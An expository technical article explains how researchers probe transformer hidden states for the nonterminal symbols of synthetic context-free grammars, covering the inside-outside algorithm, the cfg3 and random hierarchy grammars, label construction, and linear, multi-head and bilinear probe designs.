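# Probing transformer hidden states for nonterminal symbols in synthetic context-free grammars

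## Grammars, parse trees and probes

A context-free grammar is a set of rewriting rules that generates strings of symbols. Each string has a parse tree containing intermediate symbols, called nonterminals, that do not appear in the finished string. Since 2023, several researchers have trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, only on strings from artificial grammars, and have then looked for the nonterminals in the trained networks. They mainly use probes, small classifiers that predict labels from a network's internal vectors. The network never received these labels in training.

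The central study, Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2023), used the cfg3 grammars, whose strings run to hundreds of symbols. Allen-Zhu and Li chose context-free grammars because there is a textbook algorithm for parsing context-free languages. Showing that a network performs a task in a particular way requires a known algorithm to compare it with, and most of the impressive things language models do have none.

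### A grammar with twelve strings

A toy grammar is enough to fix the terms:

```
S → A B | B B A
A → x y | y y x
B → y x | x x y
```

The *terminals*, x and y, are the symbols that appear in finished strings. The *nonterminals*, S, A and B, appear only during a derivation, which always starts from the root, S. Each *rule* replaces the nonterminal on the left of the arrow with a sequence on the right, where vertical bars separate alternatives. "Context-free" means that a rule for A applies wherever A appears, regardless of the symbols around it. We also assume that the two alternatives for each nonterminal are equally likely. Adding these probabilities to the rules makes the grammar a probabilistic context-free grammar, or PCFG.

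A derivation starts from S. If S becomes A B, A becomes yyx and B becomes yx, the result is yyxyx. This string has probability 1/8 because it takes three choices, each between two equally likely options. The grammar has 12 strings, the shortest being xyyx and the longest xxyxxyyyx. Four come from A B, with probability 1/8 each, and eight from B B A, with probability 1/16 each. No two derivations produce the same string.

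The *parse tree* records the derivation, with S at the top (level 1), A and B beneath it (level 2), and the terminals at the bottom (level 3). A *constituent* is the substring that one nonterminal in the tree produced. Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, write a parse tree as a list of labelled spans. The tree of yyxyx is then (S, 1, 5), (A, 1, 3), (B, 4, 5), where the numbers give each span's first and last positions.

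Positions 2 and 3 of this string hold "yx", one of B's two expansions, but both symbols belong to the yyx that A produced. Positions 3 and 4 hold "xy", a possible expansion of A, but the x comes from A and the y from B. This ambiguity is local because the whole string determines which reading of a substring is correct. The grammar has no global ambiguity, in which a whole string has several parses.

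### Parsing with a table

The standard method for finding the tree is dynamic programming, which stores the answers to small problems and combines them to solve larger ones. The parser keeps a table with one entry for each nonterminal and each span, recording whether that nonterminal can produce exactly that stretch of the string. The string yyxyx has 15 spans, so with three nonterminals the table has 45 entries. Among the two-symbol spans, the parser finds a B at positions 2–3, an A at 3–4 and a B at 4–5. Among the three-symbol spans, it finds an A at 1–3. To check whether S can produce the whole string, it tries every way of cutting positions 1 to 5 into pieces already in the table. An A at 1–3 followed by a B at 4–5 works. B B A fails because no B starts at position 1.

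Five entries are true, but only three of them belong to the tree. Allen-Zhu and Li note that every constituent has a true entry, though a true entry may not be a constituent. They call the entries on the tree the "backbone" of the computation. This matters for reading their results, because a classifier that learns to predict constituents tests only for the backbone.

The table saves work because different trees share pieces. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, counts 1,872 different tree shapes for a grammar with just three layers of rules and two or three symbols on each rule's right-hand side. Going through the shapes one at a time soon becomes impractical, whereas the work to fill in the table grows with the cube of the string's length.

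The *inside-outside algorithm* puts probabilities where the table had yes or no. The inside probability α(N, i, j) is the probability that the nonterminal N, given that it is there, produces exactly the symbols from position i to position j. For a rule that leads straight to terminals it is the probability of the rule. For larger spans it follows from smaller ones, and with two-symbol rules the recursion is

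α(N, i, j) = Σ Pr[N → P Q] · α(P, i, k) · α(Q, k+1, j),

where the sum runs over all rules for N and all cutting points k. (A three-symbol rule such as S → B B A needs a second cut.) For yyxyx, S over the whole string gets 1/2 · 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/8, the probability of the string itself.

The outside probability β(N, i, j) covers the rest. It is the probability that the grammar, starting from the root, produces everything outside positions i to j together with an N that fills the gap. The calculation runs from the top down, starting with a value of 1 for the root over the whole string:

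β(N, i, j) = Σ Pr[P → N Q] · α(Q, j+1, k) · β(P, i, k) + Σ Pr[P → Q N] · α(Q, k, i−1) · β(P, k, j).

The first sum covers the case where N is the left child of some P, and the second covers the case where N is the right child. The value for the A at positions 1–3 is 1/2 for the rule S → A B times 1/2 for the B beside it, or 1/4. The value for the candidate B at positions 2–3 is zero because no derivation leaves a single y to its left.

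| Symbol | Positions | Substring | Inside | Outside | Product | Constituent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S | 1–5 | yyxyx | 1/8 | 1 | 1/8 | yes |
| A | 1–3 | yyx | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | yes |
| B | 4–5 | yx | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | yes |
| B | 2–3 | yx | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | no |
| A | 3–4 | xy | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | no |

The product is the joint probability of the string and of that symbol over that span. Dividing by the probability of the string, 1/8, gives the chance that the span really is such a constituent. Here the answer is always 1 or 0, but under global ambiguity it can fall in between. The two "yx" rows have the same inside probability, so only the outside probability tells them apart. (Some texts swap the letters α and β.)

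### What a transformer computes

A transformer turns each symbol of its input into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step gives each position a weighted mixture of information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. The vector at one position after one layer is a *hidden state*. Allen-Zhu and Li used the architecture of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, so the string yyxyx produces 60 hidden states, none of them labeled with a nonterminal such as A or B.

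A *next-token model* learns to predict the symbol that follows, and its hidden state at each position depends only on the symbol there and the ones before it. Even in the toy grammar, predicting the next symbol can require more than the last few symbols. For example, xyyx and xxyyx end in the same four symbols but continue differently. The string xyyx is complete, so an end marker must follow. The string xxyyx consists of two Bs (xxy and yx) with an A yet to come, so the next symbol is x or y with equal probability.

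A *masked-token model*, such as BERT, receives a string with some symbols hidden and learns to predict them from the symbols on both sides. For example, two strings fit y??xxy: yyxxxy, which parses as A B and has probability 1/8, and yxyxxy, which parses as B B A and has probability 1/16. The best prediction therefore assigns probability 2/3 to "yx" and 1/3 to "xy".

Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that the inside-outside algorithm reaches the lowest possible masked-token loss on text from a PCFG. Parley uses the same algorithm to compute the best possible guess at a string's last symbol. These results give reason to expect something like parse information inside a well-trained model, but they don't prove it is there. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that ordinary training may never produce a transformer that runs such an algorithm, even if one exists. A network could also do just as well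 on a language of 12 strings by memorising them, though this isn't feasible for the hardest cfg3 grammar, which probably has more than 10^80 strings.

### Linear probes

To look for the symbols directly, researchers freeze the trained model, run it on fresh strings, and store the hidden state h at some layer and position along with a label from the grammar. The label may be the *ancestor symbol*, meaning the nonterminal at a given level whose constituent contains the position, or it may record whether the position is a *boundary*, where a constituent of that level ends. At position 5 of yyxyx the level-2 ancestor is B, and the position is a boundary. A linear probe computes

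softmax(Wh + b),

where W is a matrix with one row for each possible label and b adds one number per label. Softmax exponentiates the resulting scores and divides each by their total, so that they become probabilities. A probe that tells A from B on vectors of 768 numbers has 1,538 adjustable numbers of its own. Fitting it means choosing W and b so that the correct labels get high probability. Its accuracy on new strings is the result.

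Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes for networks that classify images. They compared probes to thermometers because probes can take readings at many places in a network without influencing it. They also noted that fitting a probe is a convex problem. The fit therefore cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, so a low score is unlikely to result from an unlucky training run.

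No layer can add information about the input, as Alain and Bengio stress. The string yyxyx already determines its own parse, so a sufficiently powerful classifier could parse it from the raw symbols. A linear probe, however, can only compute weighted sums of the numbers in h, so a high score indicates that the symbol is present in a form that such sums can extract. Allen-Zhu and Li keep the probe linear but let it draw on hidden states at many positions.

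### From English to artificial grammars

Syntactic probing became popular through work on English. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for dependency trees, which link words directly to other words, in the hidden states of the language models ELMo and BERT. Their structural probe is a single matrix, fitted so that the squared distance between two words' transformed vectors matches the number of links between those words in the tree. On newspaper sentences, it recovered 82.5% of the links from the larger BERT model, compared with 59.8% from a network layer with random weights and 48.9% for a tree that chains each word to the next. Two slightly earlier studies are closer in design to the work on artificial grammars. Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018), in *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax*, predicted the labels of the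 constituents one, two and three levels above each English word from the hidden states of recurrent networks, an older type that reads one word at a time. They predicted the nearest label correctly 92% of the time from a language model's second layer, compared with 82% for guessing each word's most common label. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, trained networks to calculate nested arithmetic expressions such as (10 − (5 + 3)) in order to study hierarchy apart from the other complications of language.

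A probe on English can link "dog" to "barked" because dogs bark, without relying on syntax. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) replaced many of the words in test sentences with pronounceable nonsense while leaving the grammar intact, and the score of one of their two probes fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across three models. They did not conclude that the models lack syntax, since the fault may lie in the probes, and they suggested using artificial treebanks (collections of parsed sentences). Word distance is another confound. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) found that structural probes favour links between nearby words, and that a distance of three words between subject and verb cut accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across ordinary text, the probes still did far better than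 the untransformed hidden states.

Symbols such as x and y in an artificial grammar have no meaning, so word meaning cannot reveal the syntax. The program that generates a string also records its tree, so the labels are exact and avoid the disagreements of human annotation. Because the rule probabilities are known, the inside-outside algorithm can compute the best possible prediction for comparison with a model's. New test strings are also easy to generate. Other shortcuts are still possible. In the toy grammar, a classifier given only a string's length would name its last constituent correctly 15 times out of 16, because the A B strings are short and the B B A strings are long.

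Research on these grammars addresses three questions. The most basic is whether a probe can read the nonterminals off the hidden states. If it can, the second question is what that shows about how the model handles a string. In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post on his method, Hewitt acknowledged that a probe can show only whether a model holds something in a form that particular probe can extract, not whether the model has learned it. The third question is whether the model uses these symbols when it makes its predictions. Answering it takes an intervention, a deliberate change to a hidden state to see how the output responds, and such experiments are still uncommon. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models and found that 19% used interventional methods.

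## Choosing a grammar and computing the labels

All three questions depend on the choice of grammar. Unlike the toy grammar, a useful one has far too many strings for a network to memorise. Its nonterminals should also be hard to guess from neighbouring symbols, or a high probe score would mean little. The network must still be able to learn the grammar. Each string should have only one parse, so that the probe has a single correct label to predict.

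Another problem is that different grammars can generate the same strings, so the strings alone don't determine the nonterminals. For example, twelve rules that each expand S directly into one of the toy language's 12 strings would generate the same language with the same probabilities, without using A or B. If a probe fails to find A and B in a network, the network may therefore represent the language in a different way. Allen-Zhu and Li wanted grammars with a "canonical representation" and chose layered ones, in which every symbol belongs to one level and expands only into symbols of the next level down.

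### The cfg3 family

The cfg3 grammars have seven levels, with the root at level 1 and the terminals at level 7. Every rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level, and all the rules for a symbol are equally likely. The five hard versions have three symbols at each level below the root, including the terminals 1, 2 and 3. Six rounds of rewriting can produce at most 3^6 = 729 symbols, but most strings have roughly 200 to 350.

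| Grammar | Rules per nonterminal | Median length | Middle half of lengths | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cfg3b | 2 | 278 | 251–308 | 342 |
| cfg3i | 2 | 307 | 276–340 | 386 |
| cfg3h | 2 or 3 | 238 | 202–270 | 300 |
| cfg3g | 3 | 258 | 212–294 | 341 |
| cfg3f | 3 or 4 | 247 | 191–302 | 364 |

The grammars get harder down the table. The first two have the same number of rules, but in cfg3b neighbouring symbols within a rule always differ, which makes parsing a little easier.

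In one grammar that Allen-Zhu and Li print in full, two of the level-6 symbols (the level nearest the string) have these rules:

```
8 → 3 1 1 | 1 2 | 3 3 1
9 → 1 2 1 | 3 3 | 1 1
```

Suppose a string contains 3 3 1 2. This could be a 9 (3 3) followed by an 8 (1 2), or an 8 (3 3 1) followed by a constituent that starts with 2, such as the 2 2 1 that the third level-6 symbol, 7, can produce. To choose between these readings, a parser has to check which sequences of 7s, 8s and 9s the level-5 symbols can produce, and the same difficulty arises at that level.

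Having few symbols makes this worse. Three symbols can form only 9 pairs and 27 triples, or 36 possible right-hand sides. In cfg3f the three nonterminals of the level above have 9 to 12 rules between them, so a stretch of the string that isn't a constituent will often look like one. The family also has two easy versions, cfg3e1 and cfg3e2, with many more symbols. At its widest level cfg3e1 has 81, which can form 6,561 pairs and 531,441 triples, while the level above has only 27 nonterminals to produce them. Few stretches match a rule by accident, so a parser can usually accept a match on sight. (The caption of one figure in the paper, and the opening of its appendix, state this relation the wrong way round.)

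English grammars are easy for the same reason. Allen-Zhu and Li extracted one from the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed English sentences. In that grammar, an adverb followed by an adjective must belong to an adjective phrase. Its strings average 28 symbols, and a transformer with only 135,000 parameters generated grammatical ones about 95% of the time. Models that small could not learn cfg3f, which is close to the limit of what the 86-million-parameter GPT-2 small architecture can learn.

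### Index, symbol and boundary

The recorded tree of a string supplies its labels directly. Let s(ℓ, 1), s(ℓ, 2), … be the symbols at level ℓ of the tree, from left to right. For yyxyx, level 2 is the sequence A, B. Let par(ℓ, j) be the place, in the sequence one level up, of the parent of the j-th symbol at level ℓ. With L levels in total, Allen-Zhu and Li define three labels for each position i of the string:

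- The *ancestor index* p_ℓ(i) gives the place of i's ancestor in the level-ℓ sequence. It starts from p_L(i) = i at the level of the terminals and works upwards: p_ℓ(i) = par(ℓ+1, p_{ℓ+1}(i)).
- The *ancestor symbol* is the symbol at that place, s_ℓ(i) = s(ℓ, p_ℓ(i)).
- The *boundary* label b_ℓ(i) is 1 if i is the last position of the string or if p_ℓ(i) ≠ p_ℓ(i+1), and 0 otherwise.

For yyxyx, they come out as follows.

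| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal | y | y | x | y | x |
| Level-2 ancestor index | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Level-2 ancestor symbol | A | A | A | B | B |
| Level-2 boundary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Level-1 ancestor index | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Level-1 ancestor symbol | S | S | S | S | S |
| Level-1 boundary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The level-1 rows are useless for probing because the ancestor symbol is always S and the only boundary is the end of the string. In cfg3, this leaves levels 2 to 6.

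The index is needed to find boundaries because adjacent constituents can have the same symbol. For example, the string yxyxxy parses as B B A, so its level-2 ancestor symbols are B B B B A A. These show a change after position 4 but not the boundary at position 2, where one B ends and another begins. Boundaries are nested, so a position that ends a constituent at one level also ends one at every level nearer the string. They are very rare near the root. A cfg3 string of 250 symbols has two or three level-2 boundaries, so a classifier that always predicts "no boundary" is about 99% accurate.

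### Strings with more than one parse

Local ambiguity makes a grammar worth probing, whereas global ambiguity spoils the labels. Suppose we add the rule B → x to the toy grammar and give each of B's three rules probability 1/3. The string xyxxy now has two parses:

- A B, split as xy, xxy, with probability 1/2 · 1/2 · 1/3 = 1/12 and level-2 ancestors A A B B B;
- B B A, split as x, yx, xy, with probability 1/2 · 1/3 · 1/3 · 1/2 = 1/36 and level-2 ancestors B B B A A.

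The generating program records the derivation it followed, so the same string appears with the first set of labels three-quarters of the time and with the second set the rest of the time. Even a perfect parser can therefore score at most 75% at every position except the third, where the two parses agree.

A rule of length 1 caused the ambiguity here, and such rules also caused it in two other families that Allen-Zhu and Li built. The cfg8 grammars resemble cfg3 but have rules of length 1, 2 or 3, and the cfg0 grammars have 11 levels and rules of length 1 or 2. GPT-2-sized models learned to generate strings from both families almost perfectly, but Allen-Zhu and Li did not probe these models because the strings are globally ambiguous and most of their symbols have no unique ancestors. A grammar can also have too few terminal symbols. The two cfg8 grammars with the most rules needed a fourth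 terminal, because with three a random string would have been too few edits away from a valid one.

Allen-Zhu and Li designed the cfg9 family to have uneven trees that they could still probe. It has four symbols at each level below the root, and only one nonterminal per level may have a rule of length 1. They drew a grammar at random, generated a few strings from it and parsed them. If the parses were not unique, they drew another grammar. This test doesn't guarantee that every string has a single parse, and they describe the labels only as mostly unique. For cfg3, they likewise say that the labels are unique with high probability. Anyone reusing these grammars could parse a larger sample and report how many strings have more than one parse, since that number limits the best possible probe score.

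Another option is to keep the ambiguous strings and train the probe on probabilities instead of single labels. The inside-outside algorithm gives the probability of each nonterminal over each span. For xyxxy, this is 3/4 for an A over positions 1–2 and for a B over positions 3–5, and 1/4 for each of the three constituents in the other parse. Adding up a nonterminal's probabilities over the spans that contain a position gives its target at that position. Position 1 is under an A with probability 3/4 and under a B with probability 1/4, while position 3 is under a B with probability 1. In a layered grammar, these probabilities sum to 1 at every position and level, so they can replace the labels as training targets.

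Zhao and colleagues probed for span probabilities of this kind. When they needed a single tree, they used a standard method that scores each span by its most probable symbol and picks the tree with the highest total. On xyxxy it would pick A B, whose two level-2 spans total 3/4 + 3/4, against 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4. A probe trained on the probabilities is a stricter test of the network than one trained on labels, because it scores well only if the hidden states reflect how likely each parse is.

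### Random grammars and the density of rules

Drawing grammars until one passes a test gives little control over how ambiguous the chosen grammar is. The *random hierarchy model*, used by physicists who study deep learning, is more adjustable. It generates layered grammars with random rules. In its original form, all the rules have the same length, so every string has a tree of the same shape.

Labels are easier to compute when every tree has the same shape. Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, used a closely related model in which every rule produces a pair of symbols. After four rounds of rewriting, every string has 16 symbols, and constituents end at every second, fourth and eighth position. No pair has two possible parents, so one can recover every hidden symbol with certainty by working up from the string, pair by pair. Computing exact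 probabilities, even for strings with masked symbols, takes one pass up the tree and one pass down, so the work grows only in proportion to the size of the tree, much more slowly than in general parsing. The fixed shape also helped Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, calculate the correlations between symbols analytically.

The drawback of a fixed-shape grammar is that phrase boundaries fall at the same positions in every string, so a classifier could label them from position alone, without parsing. Experiments with such a grammar can test whether a network infers the hidden symbols, but not whether it finds the phrases.

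Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, therefore introduced a version in which tree shapes vary. Each level has v symbols. Each nonterminal has m₂ rules that produce pairs and m₃ rules that produce triples. These are drawn at random without replacement from the v² possible pairs and v³ possible triples at the next level, so no pair or triple has more than one parent. In their experiments, each nonterminal expands into a pair or a triple with equal probability.

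The density f sets the number of rules for each nonterminal: m₂ = fv for pairs and m₃ = fv² for triples. Since each level has v nonterminals, f is the fraction of all pairs, and of all triples, that some rule can produce. Parley used v = 8 and f = 1/4 for his transformers. Each nonterminal then has 2 rules for pairs and 16 for triples, so the 8 nonterminals at a level can together produce 16 of the 64 pairs and 128 of the 512 triples.

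Density controls local ambiguity. If a rule produces the triple a b c, then with probability f some other rule produces the pair a b. In that case, a b c in a string may be either one constituent of three symbols or a constituent of two symbols followed by the first symbol of the next.

A whole string is ambiguous if a wrong tree for it is also grammatical. Suppose a typical tree has n nodes above the terminals. The number of tree shapes that fit the string grows roughly like 2^n. A wrong tree is grammatical only if each of its n nodes matches some rule by chance, which has probability about f^n. The expected number of grammatical wrong trees is therefore about (2f)^n. As n grows, this number shrinks towards zero if f is below 1/2 and grows exponentially if f is above 1/2.

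Parley and colleagues offer this only as a rough argument. It ignores wrong trees that reuse some of the correct constituents and so need fewer chance matches, which suggests that the true limit is lower. They also ran the inside algorithm on sampled strings and estimated the limit at about f = 3/8. Below that limit, a string can have many local ambiguities and still have only one possible tree. The calculation measured uncertainty about the root symbol, which can take v = 16 values in this model, so it would not have detected two parses with the same root. Such cases should be rare with 16 symbols per level, but with three or four it would be worth checking the lower levels separately.

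Above the limit, no classifier can be right every time. Parley and colleagues trained convolutional networks to predict the root of each string at densities of 0.6 and 0.8. The loss levelled off above zero, at the value they had calculated from the grammar's ambiguity.

Under this model, a typical string from a grammar with six layers of rules, such as cfg3, has about 244 symbols and roughly 10^38 possible tree shapes. Parley and colleagues could still run the inside algorithm at this size, partly because layering narrows the search by limiting a constituent k levels above the terminals to between 2^k and 3^k symbols. Layering also rules out recursion, so a symbol cannot contain another copy of itself the way an English clause can contain another clause. Parley and colleagues list the grammars' uniform depth as a limitation of their work.

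### What a prefix reveals

Even when a string has a unique parse, the prefix a next-token model has read may not determine it. In the toy grammar (without the extra rule), the first constituent is an A that expands to "xy" with probability 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4, or a B that expands to "xxy", also with probability 1/4. Once the model has read only "x", each has probability 1/2, so no probe on that hidden state can correctly predict the ancestor of position 1 more than half the time. The second symbol determines the label, because "xy" is a complete A and "xx" is a B with one symbol left.

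In general, if a classifier sees only the first i symbols, its best possible accuracy on the level-ℓ ancestor of position i is the average, over all prefixes of that length, of

max over a of Pr(s_ℓ(i) = a | x₁ … x_i).

In the toy grammar, the best guess is right with probability 1/2 at position 1, whether the string starts with x or y, and with probability 1 everywhere else, because the first constituent shows which rule expanded S and that rule determines all the later constituents. Strings have 6.25 symbols on average, and the best guess gets an average of half a symbol wrong per string, so the highest accuracy a probe can be expected to reach over all positions is 5.75/6.25, or 92%.

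In cfg3 the uncertainty can return whenever a new constituent begins and last much longer. A level-2 constituent has about 100 symbols, and the first few may be compatible with all three level-2 symbols. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that it is impossible to read all of a position's ancestors from the hidden states at and before that position, especially at the start of a string or constituent. They therefore ran a separate test limited to positions where a constituent of the relevant level ends.

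Even there, the prefix may not be enough to identify a boundary. Under the rules for 8 and 9 above, the symbols 3 3 may complete a 9 or be the first two-thirds of the 8 that produces 3 3 1. Allen-Zhu and Li acknowledge that identifying a boundary may require looking more than one symbol ahead, though they say that most cases are settled quite early.

The missing information is often available slightly further to the right. In the toy grammar, the hidden state at position 2 can reveal the ancestor of position 1 because both positions belong to the same constituent. The standard for a good score therefore depends on which hidden states the probe may read. A masked-token model uses context from both sides of every position, so the maximum score is 100% at every position when the string is unambiguous and no symbols are masked.

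### Checking that the model has learned the grammar

A probe may also score badly because the network never learned the grammar, so this needs to be checked before fitting a probe. Allen-Zhu and Li first had each model generate strings from scratch or finish strings given their first 50 symbols, then used a parser to count how many were grammatical. Random guessing would almost never pass this test, because valid cfg3f strings are a tiny fraction of the more than 10^140 possible strings of 300 or more symbols.

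A model could pass by repeating a small set of memorised strings, so they also measured variety. In one test, they examined the sequences of symbols a few levels below a given nonterminal in 20,000 generated strings. If no sequence repeats, the number of possible sequences is probably at least on the order of 20,000², or 4 × 10^8, which is more than the number of parameters in the model. The models' variety closely matched that of the true grammar.

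A model can generate varied, grammatical strings and still get their probabilities wrong. The strictest of the checks compares the model's probabilities for the next symbol with the true ones. Allen-Zhu and Li averaged the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is zero only if they are identical. The original GPT-2 design scored 0.00008 on cfg3b but 0.00455 on cfg3f. A version whose attention uses the distance between symbols instead of their absolute positions scored 0.00043 on cfg3f, about a tenth of the original's divergence. Allen-Zhu and Li say that the original design did not learn cfg3g and cfg3f well, so if a probe does worse on that model than on the others, the model may be the cause.

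An average can also hide a part of the grammar that the model has learned badly. *Unraveling Syntax*, a 2026 paper, proves that a model's total divergence breaks down into contributions from the grammar's subgrammars, the smaller grammars it contains. If a probe fails on one group of nonterminals, a researcher could therefore check whether the model's predictions are also worst in the corresponding part of the grammar.

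## Building the probe

Once a model has learned the grammar, researchers choose what kind of classifier, or probe, to fit to its hidden states. Probes differ in how many hidden states they read and how they can combine them. A more powerful probe usually finds more symbols, but it also leaves more doubt about whether the network or the probe computed those symbols.

### One hidden state

The simplest probe is linear, softmax(Wh + b), and tests whether the nonterminal symbol can be predicted from weighted sums of a single hidden state's entries.

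Parley fitted probes of this kind to models that predict the last symbol of a string. His test strings used only rules with three symbols on the right-hand side, so every string had 27 symbols and every constituent ended at a known position. He read each symbol at the position where its constituent ends. The first level-2 symbol covers positions 1 to 9, so he read it at position 9. He read two symbols from level 3, the level nearest the string, at positions 21 and 24. In his six-layer model, each probe uses a vector of 512 numbers to pick one of 8 symbols, so it has 4,104 parameters. He fitted each probe on 32,768 strings.

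A transformer can store nonterminals in this way. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) constructs a transformer by hand with separate neurons for separate grammatical states, so the affine map Wh + b is enough to tell the nonterminals apart. This proves that such a network exists, but training could still produce one that stores the same information in a way no weighted sum can extract.

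No choice of W can recover information that depends on symbols the next-token model hasn't read yet. At position 1 of a toy-grammar string, for example, the hidden state can't be used to tell whether the first constituent is an A or a B.

### The multi-head linear probe

Allen-Zhu and Li wanted to label every position, including the first in each constituent, so their probe had to read hidden states further to the right. In the toy grammar, the state at position 2 is enough to label position 1, but in cfg3 the symbols that determine a label may be much further away.

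Allen-Zhu and Li modeled their probe on an attention layer to reduce the number of weights. A linear function of all the hidden states would have 230,400 inputs for a string of 300 symbols and vectors of 768 numbers. Using a separate function for each position in a window of 512 symbols would take about 201 million weights for every symbol predicted, and the functions would also have to handle strings of different lengths.

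Let E_k(x) be the hidden state at position k of the string x, which has n positions. The probe has H "heads". Each head r has a matrix F_r, with one row for each nonterminal, and a trainable vector P_{i,r} for each position i. The scores for position i are

G_i(x) = Σ_r Σ_k w_r(i→k) · F_r E_k(x),

where r runs over the heads, k runs over the positions, and the weights are

w_r(i→k) = exp(P_{i,r} · P_{k,r}) / Σ_m exp(P_{i,r} · P_{m,r}).

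Each head turns every hidden state into one score for each nonterminal, then takes a weighted average of these scores over the whole string. The dot product of two position vectors determines how much the state at position k counts towards the label at position i, and a softmax makes the weights for each i add up to 1. The probe adds the averages from all the heads. A second probe of the same form predicts boundaries, with one yes-or-no score for each level.

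The exponentials may make this look nonlinear, but they involve only positions. Once training has fixed the position vectors, w_r(i→k) is a constant, and the formula reduces to

G_i(x) = Σ_k A_{i→k} E_k(x), with A_{i→k} = Σ_r w_r(i→k) F_r.

For strings of a given length, each A_{i→k} is the same matrix whatever symbols the string contains, so the scores are linear in the hidden states. The output of a transformer's own attention isn't linear in the hidden states, because the attention weights also depend on them.

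Because its weights are fixed, the probe can't single out the position where the current constituent ends, which changes from string to string. It can only spread its weight over nearby positions and sum the readings, some of which will come from the next constituent. A high score therefore requires hidden states whose readings still sum to the right answer when the boundaries move.

Fitting the multi-head probe is not a convex problem, unlike fitting an ordinary linear probe. The multi-head probe is linear in the hidden states but not in its own parameters, because it multiplies F_r by weights that it also learns. Training can stop at a poor solution, so a low score is worth checking with a second run.

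### Reading only the neighbourhood

The full probe could label position 40 correctly using a hidden state at position 90, so its accuracy doesn't show where the information is stored. To find out, Allen-Zhu and Li set most of the weights to zero. The *diagonal* version keeps only k = i, and the *tridiagonal* version keeps i − 1, i and i + 1. (Their printed formula has a strict inequality that would leave the diagonal version with nothing to read, but their text makes the intention clear.)

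They used these versions to test separately for ancestor symbols at the ends of constituents. If the diagonal probe succeeds there, the vector at the end of a constituent holds the constituent's symbol, and later positions could read it from that vector alone.

In a next-token model, the extra state on the right gives the tridiagonal probe one symbol of lookahead. That is sometimes enough to tell a complete 9 (3 3) from the start of an 8 (3 3 1). If the next symbol is a 2 or a 3, the 8 is ruled out, but if it is a 1, both are still possible.

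Reading an ancestor at a known boundary is a conditional test, because the experimenter knows from the labels that a constituent ends there, while the network has to infer this. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore say that one must also check that the boundary itself is predictable, and they fitted diagonal and tridiagonal probes to the boundary labels.

Allen-Zhu and Li describe setting the off-diagonal weights to zero but don't mention rescaling, so anyone rebuilding the diagonal probe has to decide whether to rescale the weights that remain. If they keep their original values, the matrix applied to E_i is Σ_r w_r(i→i) F_r, which can still vary by position. If each head's weights are rescaled to add up to 1, every remaining weight equals 1 and the heads merge into a single matrix, which gives the plain one-state probe.

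### Combining two positions

A constituent has two ends, so a probe can read the hidden state at each. Zhao and colleagues did this for masked-token models trained on text from an English-like grammar. For a span from i to j, they concatenated the two hidden states into one vector of up to 1,536 numbers. Their probe predicted the span's probability of being a constituent, relative to that of the most probable span in the sentence. They fitted a separate probe for each span length, so no probe compared short spans with long ones.

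To recover whole trees, they concatenated the state at position i with the state at the marker that opens or closes the sentence. From this, the probe predicted the change in level from the lowest node shared by symbols i − 1 and i to the lowest node shared by i and i + 1. In yyxyx, symbols 1 and 2 meet at A (level 2), as do 2 and 3. Symbols 3 and 4 meet only at S (level 1), while 4 and 5 meet at B (level 2). The targets at positions 2, 3 and 4 are therefore 0, −1 and +1, and the drop at position 3 marks the end of the A. A program can rebuild the tree from such a sequence.

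A linear probe on two concatenated vectors computes W₁h_i + W₂h_j, which isn't enough when the meaning of one vector depends on the other. Suppose one nonterminal produces xy or yx, and another produces xx or yy. Let u and v stand for the two symbols, with +1 for x and −1 for y. A linear probe needs a score au + bv + c that is positive for xy and yx and negative for xx and yy. The scores for xy and yx add up to 2c, as do the scores for xx and yy, so c would have to be both positive and negative. The score −uv has the right sign in all four cases.

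A *bilinear* probe supplies such products. Its score for a nonterminal is

h_iᵀ M h_j = Σ_a Σ_b M_ab · h_i[a] · h_j[b],

with one adjustable weight for every pair of coordinates. "Bilinear" means linear in each vector while the other stays fixed. With three vectors the form is trilinear, and *multilinear* is the general term. The name is easy to confuse with "multi-head", but the two designs are very different. A multi-head probe can read hundreds of hidden states and only ever adds them up. A bilinear probe reads two and multiplies them. If every hidden state doubles, the multi-head scores double and the bilinear scores quadruple. The bilinear form is also expensive: with vectors of 768 numbers, M has 589,824 entries for each nonterminal, compared with 1,536 weights for a linear probe on the concatenated pair.

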